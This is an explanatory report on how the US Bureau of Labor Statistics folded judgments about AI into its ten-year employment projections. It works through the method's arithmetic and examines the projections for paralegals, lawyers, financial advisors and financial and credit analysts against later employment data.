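# How the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected AI's effect on legal, financial and engineering jobs

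## How does BLS turn a judgment about AI into a job projection?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's agency for employment and price statistics, publishes employment projections every year. They estimate how many jobs each of about 800 occupations will have ten years on if certain stated assumptions hold. Each edition, or projections cycle, is named for its first and last years. BLS projected that total employment would grow 4.0 percent in the 2023–33 cycle, 3.1 percent in 2024–34 (*Employment Projections — 2024−2034*, 2025) and 3.5 percent in 2025–35, from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million (*Employment Projections*, 2026). Students, parents, jobseekers and career counselors use the figures to find occupations in demand, and state agencies and policymakers use them to decide which training to pay for.

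*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), a February 2025 article by three BLS economists, explains how the agency handled AI in its 2023–33 projections. Public interest in AI had grown since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or designs. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which works with text. The article presents case studies of computer, legal, business and financial, and architecture and engineering occupations. It uses the information BLS had in June 2024, when staff were finishing the projections, and the economists acknowledge that others could interpret that information differently.

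The economists project AI's effect on the number of jobs, which is only one part of its effect on work. A technology can change how people spend the day without changing how many of them have jobs, and the economists give smartphones as an example. Much of the article is about whether AI will augment workers, by helping people whom employers still need, or replace them, by doing work that people were paid for so that fewer of them are needed.

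### From the whole economy down to one occupation

BLS projects employment in six steps, according to the *Employment Projections* chapter of its *Handbook of Methods*. Staff project, in order, the labor force, the size of the economy, what buyers will purchase, each industry's output, the jobs each industry needs to produce that output, and how those jobs divide among occupations. They repeat the steps until the results are consistent with one another.

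BLS largely determines the total number of jobs at the start by assuming full employment in the target year. Under this assumption, some people are between jobs but nobody is out of work because demand is weak, so the number of jobs closely follows the number of people in the labor force. The projections therefore cannot show mass unemployment, whatever BLS concludes about AI. For the same reason, the movement from 4.0 to 3.1 to 3.5 percent is not evidence that BLS changed its mind about AI.

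What AI can do in this framework is move jobs around, and it has two ways in, which BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* describes. (That page now writes "Super Intelligence" for AI, as current BLS pages do, because of a September 2026 order to federal agencies that Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.)

One way BLS can include a judgment about AI is by adjusting its projection of an industry's productivity. BLS estimates the hours of labor an industry needs from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a trend that represents technological change. Analysts compare the resulting productivity growth with the industry's history and can change it if they expect a break from that history. For example, suppose a hypothetical industry has 100,000 jobs and its output will grow 15.5 percent over the decade. If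 output per job rises 10 percent, the industry will need 105,000 jobs, or 5 percent more. If AI instead raised output per job by 15.5 percent without affecting sales, the industry would need no extra jobs.

The other way BLS can account for AI is by changing the staffing pattern, the share of an industry's jobs that each occupation holds. The National Employment Matrix lists these shares for the current year and as projected ten years later. In the invented industry, an occupation with 20 percent of the jobs starts with 20,000. If the industry grows 5 percent and the occupation's share stays the same, the occupation grows to 21,000 jobs. If BLS cuts the share by a tenth, to 18 percent, the occupation ends with 18,900 jobs. If BLS cuts it by a fifth, to 16 percent, the occupation ends with 16,800.

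If an industry grows by a fraction *g* and the occupation's share of it changes by a fraction *s*, the occupation's jobs change by (1 + *g*)(1 + *s*) − 1. In the example, cutting the share by just under 5 percent cancels the industry's growth. So whether BLS projects that an occupation will grow or shrink can depend on a judgment about a fairly small change in its share, particularly when industries are growing slowly.

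Occupations' shares of an industry's jobs must add up to 100 percent, so a change in the staffing pattern cannot shrink the industry. When the occupation ends at 18,900 jobs instead of 21,000, the other 2,100 go to other occupations in the same industry, which end at 86,100 instead of 84,000.

BLS sorts its reasons for changing a share, which it calls utilization factors, into five kinds:

- a change in what the industry produces (demand)
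- a change in who employs the workers (sourcing)
- a change in how much each worker gets done (productivity)
- a shift of tasks from one occupation to another (occupational substitution)
- a shift of tasks from people to machines or software (capital/labor substitution)

AI could plausibly appear under any of them, but augmentation has no category of its own. If a tool augments nine people so that they can do the work of ten, BLS would record a productivity change that lowers the occupation's share. Whether the tenth job remains depends on demand for the work, which is a separate judgment.

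### How large is a "moderate" change?

Analysts made hundreds of these judgments each cycle, and BLS used to publish guidelines to keep them consistent. *Factors Affecting Industry Employment and Occupational Utilization, 2006–16* defines a small change in an occupation's share of an industry's jobs as 10 percent, a moderate one as 20 percent, a large one as 35 percent and a very large one as 50 percent. BLS had used the same steps for the 2002–12 cycle. These must be percentages of the share, not percentage points, because an occupation with 2 percent of an industry's jobs cannot lose 10 points. In the invented industry, a moderate cut leaves 16,800 jobs, a large one 13,650 and a very large one 10,500.

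The four adjectives cover a wide range. A change labeled "moderate" is fairly drastic, since it takes an occupation from 5 percent growth to a 16 percent decline.

The current handbook no longer includes the scale, and it is unclear whether staff still use it internally. Analysts still decide whether a trend will raise or lower demand and by how much, and they still combine the effects into one number for each share. BLS does not publish that number, and its table of utilization factors gives only a direction and a reason. In the 2024–34 edition, for instance, the share of insurance claims adjusters decreases because software and AI will automate much of their work. The share of information security analysts increases because of cyberattacks, "offset slightly" by the efficiencies of automation and AI.

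BLS doesn't publish a version of its projections without AI, so outsiders can't work out the AI effect by subtraction. In *Employment Outlook*, a set of slides for a National Academies panel, Machovec (2025) stated that the projections program does not calculate an impact from AI alone. The historical data also reflect all technological change at once. Any claim that BLS "expects AI to eliminate" some number of jobs in an occupation therefore relies on a number that someone other than BLS calculated.

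### When BLS adjusts and when it waits

By default, BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace. It departs from that trend for a new technology only when it has what it calls "convincing evidence." The argument for this caution is that employers take a long time to work out how to use a new tool, so jobs disappear more slowly than technologists predict.

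BLS staff began with measures of AI exposure, which rate how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks. Their poster, *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, names two sets of scores. Felten and colleagues (2021) asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had people and an LLM judge whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes. BLS staff used the scores to choose which occupations to research. They then conducted interviews, read articles and papers, and wrote a report of their findings before changing the model.

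In hindsight, BLS looks wise to have used the scores only to pick topics and not to set the projections. The economist Levanon compared both rankings with federal occupational data for 2025 and found that they had misidentified which jobs would decline. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while much of the professional and managerial work that the rankings rate as equally or more exposed grew faster. One ranking had a modest positive correlation with job growth (+0.28). But using poor scores to pick topics can still do harm, because an occupation that scores low is less likely to get the research that would justify adjusting its projection.

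Machovec and colleagues give two precedents for how BLS decides. The first concerns photographic process workers, who develop and print film. In the early 2000s BLS had no historical data showing a decline in the occupation, but it adjusted its model because digital cameras were already replacing film cameras and the consequence for photo labs was clear. It projected that employment would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. Employment actually fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, and by 2023 it was down to 9,200.

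BLS correctly projected a decline but badly underestimated its size, though the economists present the projection as a success. A fall of 23.6 percent would have left about 66,000 jobs, more than twice as many as survived. BLS had thought the evidence in this case was clear enough to act on.

BLS held off on adjusting its projections for truck drivers in the 2010s, despite much speculation that autonomous vehicles would put them out of work. It judged that regulation and public safety concerns would delay the technology's use for some time. Employment of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

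Machovec and colleagues class generative AI with autonomous vehicles, as a brand-new technology whose usefulness, cost and regulation are all hard to foresee. That comparison is reasonable for the scale of AI's effects but less convincing for their timing, where AI in an office looks more like the digital camera. BLS expected regulation and safety concerns to delay autonomous trucks, while the same article reports that law firms were already using some generative AI tools.

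BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers 2014–24, provides a broader test of the agency's judgment than two selected cases can. It reports that BLS correctly projected growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups. It also compares BLS's projections with those of a naïve model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. Summed over detailed occupations, the errors in those shares were 19.6 for BLS and 21.1 for the naïve model, so BLS's total error was about 7 percent smaller. BLS was closer than the naïve model for the architecture and engineering group and for business and financial operations. The naïve model was slightly closer for legal occupations because the group's share hardly changed.

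Heppner (2025) similarly found that BLS often gets the direction right but has historically understated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. BLS had the most trouble projecting the effects of technological shifts. For example, it projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, but the occupation grew 553 percent. Such errors occur in both directions, so they are a reason to expect larger gains and losses than the published figures show, but not to assume that AI will eliminate more jobs than BLS projects. BLS itself advises readers to focus on direction and relative size rather than exact values.

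### If AI moves faster than past technologies

BLS's default assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace is the part of its method most open to criticism. BLS concedes in its August 2026 technical note that if technology advances much more rapidly than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results." The August 2025 release used the same words.

The note also defends BLS's decision to present the historical scenario. BLS could include faster productivity growth from AI in its model, and because the model assumes full employment, the result would be a larger economy. If productivity rose equally in every industry, output and output per worker would grow together, so the job projections would not change. If it rose unequally, the model could show jobs shifting between industries, but BLS has no data on which industries would gain more and regards any figures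 it might use as highly speculative.

The point about equal gains is correct but follows from the full-employment assumption, so it does not address the fear that AI will leave people without work. With the point about unequal gains, BLS nearly concedes the objection, since few people expect AI to speed up law offices and roofing crews by the same amount. The remaining reason, the lack of data, is a serious one, because an agency whose numbers influence training budgets would find it hard to defend inventing a productivity boom industry by industry. Still, the historical pace is also an assumption about AI, and the lack of data does not make it the most likely one.

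Most economists seemed to share BLS's view, at least in the spring of 2026. The *Oman Observer*, in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, described a survey in which most respondents expected somewhat faster growth without a large departure from historical patterns. They thought rapid improvement in AI was unlikely but plausible, and expected that it would increase inequality and eliminate millions of jobs. BLS presents only one scenario, so it has no figures for people who want to plan for rapid improvement.

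BLS has kept making revisions within its own scenario. Its August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, reports that research for the 2025–35 cycle covered image and video generation and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as well as LLMs. Most of the resulting changes were in computer and mathematical occupations; arts, design, entertainment, sports and media; various business administration jobs (spanning business and financial operations, sales and office support); and the legal services industry. For some of these changes, BLS adjusted or removed older factors. The factsheet doesn't give the size of the changes.

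BLS projects growth in some areas on the list and decline in others. From 2025 to 2035, it expects employment in computer and mathematical occupations to grow 7.3 percent, about twice the average, and office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any major group. Architecture and engineering is not on the list.

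## Why did BLS expect AI to hold back paralegals more than lawyers?

BLS projected that from 2023 to 2033 the number of lawyers would grow 5.2 percent, from 859,000 to 903,300, while the number of paralegals and legal assistants would grow only 1.2 percent, from 366,200 to 370,500. Paralegals support lawyers by researching the law, organizing files and drafting documents. Machovec and colleagues expected generative AI to affect employment of paralegals and legal assistants more than employment in any other legal occupation.

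### Who drafts and who checks

The argument is that LLMs can search a huge number of documents and summarize what they find, which shortens document review, research and drafting. These tasks make up much of a paralegal's work, so a firm with good AI tools can handle the same cases with fewer paralegal hours.

AI saves lawyers time too, but Machovec and colleagues expected lawyers to keep more of their work than paralegals would. Someone still has to check an AI-written brief for biases and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), supply context that the tools lack, and make sure that ambiguous passages mean what the client intended. Clients may also prefer advice from a person, and lawyers can spend the hours they save on trial preparation or on finding new clients.

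Suppose a legal memo takes a paralegal eight hours to research and draft and a lawyer two hours to check. With an LLM, the paralegal spends one hour on it, and the lawyer spends three because the LLM may have invented some of the citations. The firm would need eight times as many memos to keep its paralegals as busy as before. Its lawyers would be busier even if the number of memos stayed the same.

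The last step of the argument is that if AI reduces billable hours, firms can charge less, and cheaper legal help may attract more work. Machovec and colleagues didn't estimate how much more. If AI cut the hours in each case by 20 percent, lawyers would need 25 percent more cases to work the same total hours, and it is unclear whether a 20 percent price cut would bring in that many. UPCEA and Lightcast's *Jobs of the Future and the Present* (2024) suggests that AI will also raise new legal and ethical questions, perhaps causing more disputes and so more legal work. But none of this is specific to lawyers, since extra cases need paralegals too.

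BLS's job profiles suggest that the two occupations differ less than the argument implies. *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists duties that include gathering the facts of a case, obtaining affidavits, scheduling witness interviews and handling exhibits at trial. According to the profile, paralegals "spend most of their time with clients and colleagues." If contact with people protects lawyers, it should give paralegals some protection too. Lawyers' main duties, as listed in BLS's *Lawyers*, also include research and preparing documents.

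Paralegals' lower pay could also work in their favor. In May 2024 the median paralegal earned $29.33 an hour and the median lawyer $72.67. BLS expects price competition to make law firms reconsider how they staff projects, and one obvious way to save money is to have a paralegal confirm that the cases cited in an AI draft exist and support the point. The lawyer would then review only what requires legal judgment. This could move a good deal of checking from lawyers to paralegals, though not all of it, because only the lawyer is licensed to practice law.

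### Where the difference enters the projection

BLS projected that employment in the legal services industry would grow 1.6 percent from 2023 to 2033, compared with 4.0 percent for the whole economy, partly because it expected more law firms to adopt AI tools. Slow growth in this industry affects paralegals more than lawyers because 74 percent of paralegals worked in it in 2024, compared with 51 percent of lawyers.

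AI also affects the projections through the staffing pattern. In its table of utilization factors for 2024–34, BLS gives AI as a reason to lower paralegals' share of jobs in all industries. The table has no such entry for lawyers, so AI affects their projection mainly through industry growth. The August 2026 factsheet is consistent with this. When BLS lists where most AI-related changes fall, it identifies the other areas by occupation but law by industry, which includes everyone who works at a law firm.

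The published figures suggest that the AI entry for paralegals explains only a little of the gap in projected growth between paralegals and lawyers. BLS projected that paralegal jobs would grow 1.2 percent from 2023 to 2033, just below the 1.6 percent it projected for legal services as a whole, while lawyer jobs would grow 5.2 percent. If lawyer jobs in legal services grew only as fast as the industry, lawyer jobs elsewhere would have to grow about 9 percent to produce the 5.2 percent total. That is unlikely, because many lawyers outside the industry work for governments or for themselves. So BLS probably expected lawyers to hold a growing share of the jobs in law firms.

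AI may have contributed to that growing share, because any share that BLS takes from support staff goes to other occupations in the industry. AI that replaces support staff can therefore raise the projection for lawyers even if it creates no new work for them. Besides paralegals, the affected support staff include legal secretaries and administrative assistants, whose employment BLS projected would fall 5.8 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 156,300 to 147,300.

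The size of the AI adjustment for paralegals is unknown. BLS projected 1.2 percent growth for paralegals, but in an industry growing by 1.6 percent, even a "small" cut on BLS's old scale would reduce an occupation's jobs by almost 9 percent. Either BLS made a much smaller cut, or something else, such as growing use of paralegals, offset most of the cut.

### A lower figure but the same gap

In the 2024–34 cycle, BLS projected that paralegal employment would barely change, from 376,200 to 376,800, and that the number of lawyers would grow from 864,800 to 900,700. Both growth rates were about a percentage point lower than in the previous cycle, but projected growth for all occupations fell by about the same amount, so the drop may not reflect a harsher view of AI. The fairer comparison is the gap to the average, which is an occupation's projected growth minus that of all occupations in the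 same cycle.

| | Growth, 2023–33 (%) | Gap to the average (points) | Growth, 2024–34 (%) | Gap to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 4.0 | | 3.1 | |
| Legal occupations | 3.7 | −0.3 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Lawyers | 5.2 | +1.2 | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1.2 | −2.8 | 0.2 | −2.9 |

The gaps moved by a tenth of a point, which is too little to mean anything, but BLS's explanation changed. In its overview of the 2024–34 projections, BLS wrote that AI tools for contract review, discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) and research were likely to limit growth in paralegal jobs. In its profile of lawyers for the same cycle, BLS didn't mention AI and warned only that some routine legal work may be automated or go to cheaper providers.

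A larger change came one cycle earlier. South University's *US. Bureau of Labor Statistics on Paralegals and Assistants* reports that BLS projected growth of about 4 percent for paralegals in 2022–32, roughly the average for all occupations. Athens Tech's *Paralegal Studies* gives the 2019–29 projection as 10 percent. In the cycle that Machovec and colleagues describe, projected growth for paralegals fell from about average to 2.8 points below average. The timing suggests that AI was part of the reason, though BLS updates many other inputs every year.

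BLS also became less optimistic about lawyers. It had projected faster-than-average growth of 10 percent for 2021–31, according to Truity. Machovec and colleagues note that the 5.2 percent growth projected for 2023–33 was lower than in either of the two preceding cycles, and they attribute it to modest productivity gains but strong demand.

For 2025–35, BLS projects that legal occupations as a group will grow about as fast as the average, with 82,600 openings a year. Group figures can hide large differences between occupations. For 2024–34, the group's projected growth of 2.7 percent combined 4.2 percent growth for lawyers with almost none for paralegals. BLS scheduled its article analyzing the new projections for late 2026, according to its *Projections Overview Articles*.

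Although BLS projected a gain of only 600 paralegal jobs over 2024–34, it also projected about 39,300 openings a year, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupations.

UPCEA and Lightcast did not project the same gap. They projected growth of 8.9 percent for paralegals and 9.8 percent for lawyers from 2024 to 2034, although they warned that firms might cut paralegal roles in the short term. BLS's gap fits a wider pattern in its projections, which the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* describes. Among the occupations most exposed to AI, BLS projected 7.2 percent growth from 2024 to 2034 for those that typically require at least a bachelor's degree, and a 4.2 percent decline for those that require some college or an associate's degree, the usual qualification for a paralegal.

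### How strong was the evidence?

Machovec and colleagues had reasonable evidence that AI would change legal work, but much less evidence about whose jobs it would affect. In a 2023 Thomson Reuters survey, 67 percent of legal, tax and accounting professionals expected AI to have a high or transformational impact on their profession within five years, though such an impact need not mean job losses. Another 2023 study estimated that 44 percent of legal tasks were susceptible to automation, which made law the second most exposed profession. Neither figure is specific to paralegals or lawyers, so the distinction between them rests mostly on reasoning about their tasks.

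The article also draws on researchers at Stanford Law School, who were studying hallucinations in legal AI tools in 2024. They described a "dizzying number" of startups and law firms advertising and using such tools. This is good evidence that firms were adopting AI, though advertising is little evidence of how much work the tools were doing. Lawyers had good reason to check the output of the tools available then, because they hallucinated.

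BLS's point about errors is the part of its case most likely to become outdated. BLS was judging the tools of June 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. If lawyers read AI drafts only because the drafts contain mistakes, they will have less to read as mistakes become rarer, and a firm might check a sample instead of every line.

Responsibility is a more durable reason to keep a lawyer involved, because clients will want someone to answer for the advice even if AI models improve. Levanon argues that exposure scores overlook accountability because it belongs to a position and doesn't appear on a list of tasks. He also expects AI to put pressure on paralegals, because their output is relatively easy to specify and verify. These points support BLS's view of the two occupations better than the argument from errors does. But the need for accountability protects the role of lawyer more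 than the number of lawyers, because one lawyer can take responsibility for more documents if each takes less time to check.

### Legal employment since the projections

So far, paralegal employment has held up better than BLS projected. BLS put it at 376,200 in 2024, up 10,000 from 2023 and already above the 370,500 it had projected for 2033. Lawyers gained only 5,800 jobs that year, from a much larger base.

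More recent figures conflict. Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary* reproduces a count of 392,880 paralegal jobs in May 2025 from BLS's survey of employers. That is 7 percent more than the 367,220 listed for May 2024 on another site that republishes BLS wage data. BLS cautions against comparing this survey's results over time, and a 7 percent jump in one year is suspiciously large. FRED's *Employed full time* uses a household survey that counts people instead of jobs. It shows full-time paralegals almost unchanged, at 380,000 in 2024 and 378,000 in 2025. Paralegal employment may be growing or flat, but neither survey suggests a steep fall has begun.

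Some other occupations did lose jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople led the losses.

Levanon calculated that lawyers' employment grew 2.5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, up from 1.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, after adjusting for the growth of the industries they work in. The data include little from 2025 and nothing from 2026, so they would not show any recent effect of AI.

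FindLaw reports that legal services employed 1.2452 million people in July 2026, 1.8 percent more than a year earlier. The industry grew more in those twelve months than BLS had projected for the ten years from 2023 to 2033. One year of growth can't refute a ten-year projection, and the total doesn't show which occupations gained jobs, but the increase makes it hard to argue that BLS was too slow to see AI shrinking law firms.

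### Does checking protect junior lawyers?

If a newly qualified lawyer drafted the memo in the example instead of a paralegal, they would lose the same seven hours of work, and the more experienced lawyer would still gain one. So the need for review mainly protects people who know enough to catch the mistakes. BLS projects employment for all lawyers together, and that total could keep growing while firms hired fewer beginners.

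There are some signs of this. FindLaw also reports National Association for Law Placement data showing that fewer 2025 law graduates got jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Employment Data Show Mixed Picture on Law Occupations* (2025) reports that unemployment among lawyers and other legal professionals rose from 1.1 percent at the end of 2024 to 1.6 percent in the second quarter of 2025. That rate is still very low, and total employment also rose.

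The clearest evidence of a split by age comes from outside law. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* describes research at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on occupations highly exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen 16 percent in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of workers over 30 had risen 6 to 12 percent. These findings make a similar split among lawyers plausible but don't establish it, because law graduates are often older than 25 and a weak market for new graduates can have other causes.

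Law firms need junior lawyers to have senior ones later. New lawyers usually start as associates on teams with more experienced colleagues, where they learn to recognize a bad argument or a missing clause. A firm that stopped hiring them would eventually run out of people who could check its AI's work. BLS projects about 31,500 openings for lawyers each year from 2024 to 2034, many of them to replace people who leave. Some of those openings will be senior positions that today's beginners will have to fill. AI might also let associates take on harder work earlier.

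This reply applies better to the profession as a whole than to any single firm. Training an associate is expensive, and a competitor can hire the associate away afterward, so each firm has a reason to let others pay for the training. Firms could hire fewer beginners for years before they ran short of experienced lawyers.

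## Why did BLS expect financial advisors and analysts to keep growing?

BLS was much more optimistic about finance than about law. It expected the number of personal financial advisors to grow 17.1 percent from 2023 to 2033, from 321,000 to 375,900, and the number of financial and investment analysts to grow 9.5 percent, from 347,400 to 380,500. The average for all occupations was 4.0 percent. In August 2026, BLS projected much slower growth for advisors, 1.4 percent from 2025 to 2035, and 7.2 percent growth for analysts.

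### Would older clients keep choosing people?

Personal financial advisors help people decide how to save, invest, insure themselves and plan for retirement. Robo-advisors are software that does part of this work. Customers typically enter their goals and how much risk they can accept, and the software spreads their money across funds according to fixed rules. Machovec and colleagues treat robo-advisors as direct competitors for advisors' core work. Clients can use a robo-advisor instead of a human advisor, whereas a law firm's AI tools mostly help the firm.

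BLS still projected fast growth for financial advisors because it expected the people most likely to want a human advisor to make up more of the market. Robo-advisors are most popular with younger people, who tend to have simple finances and to be comfortable with new technology. People near or past retirement have more savings and need more complicated advice, and their share of the population will rise through 2033.

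Machovec and colleagues cite two studies on older adults' use of robo-advisors. Wang and Pradhan found in 2020 that it was "very limited," reportedly because older adults were less likely to trust the technology. In a 2023 Investopedia survey, the vast majority of robo-advisor users were in their twenties, thirties and forties, and only 5.9 percent were in their sixties or older. That is well below this age group's share of American adults, which suggests that they use robo-advisors less, but only if the survey reached enough of them. The article doesn't give the sample size or design of either study.

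People may also keep using robo-advisors as they age. Someone who was 45 in 2023 will be 55 in 2033, nearing retirement and perhaps after a decade of taking advice from an app, so advisors might lose some clients in their fifties. This is a limited problem for BLS's projection because most retirees in 2033 would still belong to generations that rarely used robo-advisors. Everyone over 60 in 2033 was already over 50 in 2023, and few robo-advisor users were that old.

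A more serious problem is that the evidence is about an older technology. Wang and Pradhan's study came out two years before ChatGPT. A robo-advisor that follows fixed rules can't do much to help someone decide whether to sell their house before retiring, but an LLM can ask about their circumstances and attempt an answer. So clients' complicated finances protect advisors less from LLMs than from robo-advisors. Trust may still protect advisors, since people could reasonably hesitate to risk their life savings on a chatbot's answer. But older people's distrust of robo-advisors in 2020 is weak evidence of how they will feel about a different product in 2033.

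In *Not So Fast, AI*, a commentary published on an investment industry website, Hernandez (2025) argued that people still prefer human advisors and cited BLS's projections of strong demand for them. But those projections already assume that many people prefer human advisors, so they can't be evidence of that preference.

Even if clients stay with human advisors, each advisor may be able to serve more of them. Suppose an advisor spends ten hours a year on each client, four in conversation and six on research, monitoring and paperwork. If AI halves those six hours, the advisor needs seven hours per client and can serve 43 percent more clients. Demand for human advice would then have to rise by 43 percent to keep the same number of advisors as busy as before. Machovec and colleagues discuss clients who replace their advisor with software but not advisors who use AI themselves.

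Advisors might not use all the time they save to take on more clients. According to BLS's *Personal Financial Advisors*, many spend a lot of time marketing their services through seminars and networking, and they usually meet each client at least once a year. Some might use AI to meet clients more often, or to take on people whose savings are too small to be worth an advisor's time today.

### Does a human decision require as many analysts?

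Financial and investment analysts study companies and markets and recommend investments. Machovec and colleagues argue that AI's effect on these analysts depends on the employer. Some firms rely heavily on algorithms that trade throughout the day. Others invest for the long term, after a team of analysts weighs many considerations. Better software may help these teams compare investments, but people will still make the final decisions, so a "sizeable share" of institutional investment will continue to rely on analysts.

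As with lawyers, this protects the role more than the number of jobs. Suppose ten analysts each follow 20 companies for a fund manager. If AI lets each follow 40, the fund needs only five analysts, and the manager still makes every decision. Someone else often makes the final decision for analysts already. BLS's *Financial Analysts* describes people who research and recommend investments, and who may later become the portfolio or fund managers who choose which investments to make.

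The argument also covers only part of the occupation. The securities and investment industry employed 24 percent of financial and investment analysts in 2025. Banks and insurers, which also invest, employed another 18 percent. But 14 percent worked in professional, scientific and technical services and 11 percent in the management of companies, where an analyst may be helping a business run its own finances. Those jobs depend little on whether humans make the final investment decisions.

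A stronger argument, which BLS doesn't make, is that investment research is competitive. A fund profits from knowing something other investors don't, so it might use the time AI saves to study more companies or meet more executives. If its rivals have the same AI tools, it may need the extra research just to keep up.

This argument is weaker for credit analysts, who assess whether a person or business should receive a loan. A lender needs an assessment of each applicant but gains little from a second one. BLS projected that the number of credit analysts would fall 3.9 percent, from 73,700 in 2023 to 70,800 in 2033. Machovec and colleagues reason that a credit rating essentially combines a range of financial information into one score, which AI can do well.

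BLS took a similar view of two insurance occupations. It projected 4.4 percent fewer claims adjusters and 9.2 percent fewer auto damage appraisers, because AI can estimate payouts from photographs of damage. It expected the number of budget analysts to grow 3.9 percent, because they also have to present budgets and discuss the alternatives with the people affected. In these cases, BLS projected growth for occupations where much of the work is conversation rather than producing a score or an estimate.

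That distinction is sensible, but financial analysts don't fall clearly on one side of it. They also produce ratings, forecasts and written reports, which AI can help produce. And although a person at a bank may make the final decision on a loan, BLS didn't expect the number of credit analysts to grow.

### How BLS included these judgments

The utilization factors that BLS published for 2024–34 show the same differences. BLS expected an aging population to want more investment advice, so it raised advisors' projected share of jobs in securities and credit intermediation (mostly banks and other lenders), two industries that together employed 81 percent of advisors in 2025. It expected robo-advisors to offset part of the increase and labeled this offset a productivity change, although it described clients using robo-advisors "in place of" human ones, which sounds more like its category for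 software that takes over people's tasks.

BLS lowered credit analysts' share in all industries because companies are using more data and machine learning to assess credit risk. The only entry for financial and investment analysts doesn't mention AI. BLS raised their share in investment pools and funds because it expected corporations and investors to put more of their assets into managed funds. BLS doesn't list that industry among the largest employers of analysts.

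Analysts' projected growth can mostly be explained by growth in the industries that employ them. From 2024 to 2034, BLS expected employment to grow 3.4 percent in finance and insurance, 7.5 percent in professional, scientific and technical services, and 4.4 percent in the management of companies. If analysts kept the same share of jobs in each sector, their number in these sectors would grow about 4.4 percent, compared with the 5.7 percent BLS projected for the whole occupation. This comparison is rough because growth varies within each sector.

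BLS projected that financial advisor jobs would grow 9.6 percent, well above the 3.4 percent for finance, where most advisors work. Unless BLS expected the securities industry to grow unusually fast, most of the difference had to come from advisors making up a larger share of that industry's jobs. The advisor projection therefore depended much more on BLS's judgment about aging clients and robo-advisors.

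### The advisor projection collapses

The table shows four cycles of projections for both occupations. The 2022–32 figures come from BLS. The 2024–34 growth rates are calculated from job numbers on O*NET OnLine, a federal careers website that republishes BLS's national projections. The numbers for advisors come from its *National Employment Trends* page, and those for analysts come from its *Texas Employment Trends* page.

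| Cycle | All occupations, growth (%) | Advisors, growth (%) | Advisors, gap to the average (points) | Analysts, growth (%) | Analysts, gap to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | 2.8 | 12.8 | +10.0 | 7.6 | +4.8 |
| 2023–33 | 4.0 | 17.1 | +13.1 | 9.5 | +5.5 |
| 2024–34 | 3.1 | 9.6 | +6.5 | 5.7 | +2.6 |
| 2025–35 | 3.5 | 1.4 | −2.1 | 7.2 | +3.7 |

In two years BLS went from projecting that advisors would grow four times as fast as the average to projecting less than half the average rate. BLS has added a warning to its outlook that AI tools for financial advice "may moderate demand" for advisors, although it expects many consumers to keep relying on people for complex and specialized advice. Aging can't explain the lower projection, because nothing about it surprised BLS in those two years, and BLS still expects large numbers of retiring baby boomers to seek advice.

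BLS had projected 357,200 advisors for 2034 and now projects 303,500 for 2035. About half of that difference comes from slower projected growth and half from a lower estimate of current employment, which fell from 326,000 in 2024 to 299,400 in 2025. AI is probably part of the reason for the lower projection, but BLS projects staffing patterns partly from past data, so the 8 percent drop in employment could lower the projection even if BLS's view of AI stayed the same.

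It isn't clear that advisors lost jobs. In the household survey, the number of full-time advisors rose from 400,000 in 2024 to 444,000 in 2025, after two years of decline, according to FRED. That series excludes the self-employed and relies on people's descriptions of their own work. Someone who sells investments may describe themselves as a financial advisor while their employer reports them as a sales agent. Because the two sources moved in opposite directions, one year's change is weak evidence about AI. Still, BLS's estimate would have to rise by more than a quarter in eight years to reach the 375,900 advisors it once projected for 2033.

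BLS's estimates for the other two occupations moved in the direction it had projected, but much faster. Financial and investment analysts gained 29,800 jobs between 2023 and 2025, about 90 percent of the increase BLS had projected for the whole decade. The number of credit analysts fell by 9,000, to 64,700, already below the 70,800 projected for 2033. Changes in survey methods or samples may account for some of this. BLS now projects that the number of credit analysts will fall another 4.3 percent by 2035.

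In its 2025–35 outlook for financial analysts, BLS expects demand to come from new and expanding businesses, international investment and "growing volumes of data." It doesn't mention AI. But it also cited companies' use of more data as one reason to lower the projected share of credit analysts, and it doesn't explain the difference. Both could be right if investment firms use the extra data to ask new questions, while lenders use it to automate answering a question they already ask about every applicant.

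### How can a job with "very high" AI exposure grow?

In August 2026, BLS began rating every occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. Its FAQ page lists personal financial advisors as an example of "very high" exposure.

BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how the agency combined five outside sources. Three are theoretical and rate what AI could do. BLS staff had earlier used two of these, the scores by Felten and colleagues and by Eloundou and colleagues, to choose research topics. For the third, Eisfeldt and colleagues had an LLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, score tasks using Eloundou and colleagues' framework. The other two sources use records of what people have done with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic matched use of the company's Claude models to occupational tasks, and Tomlinson and colleagues of Microsoft matched use of Copilot, its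 AI assistant, to work activities.

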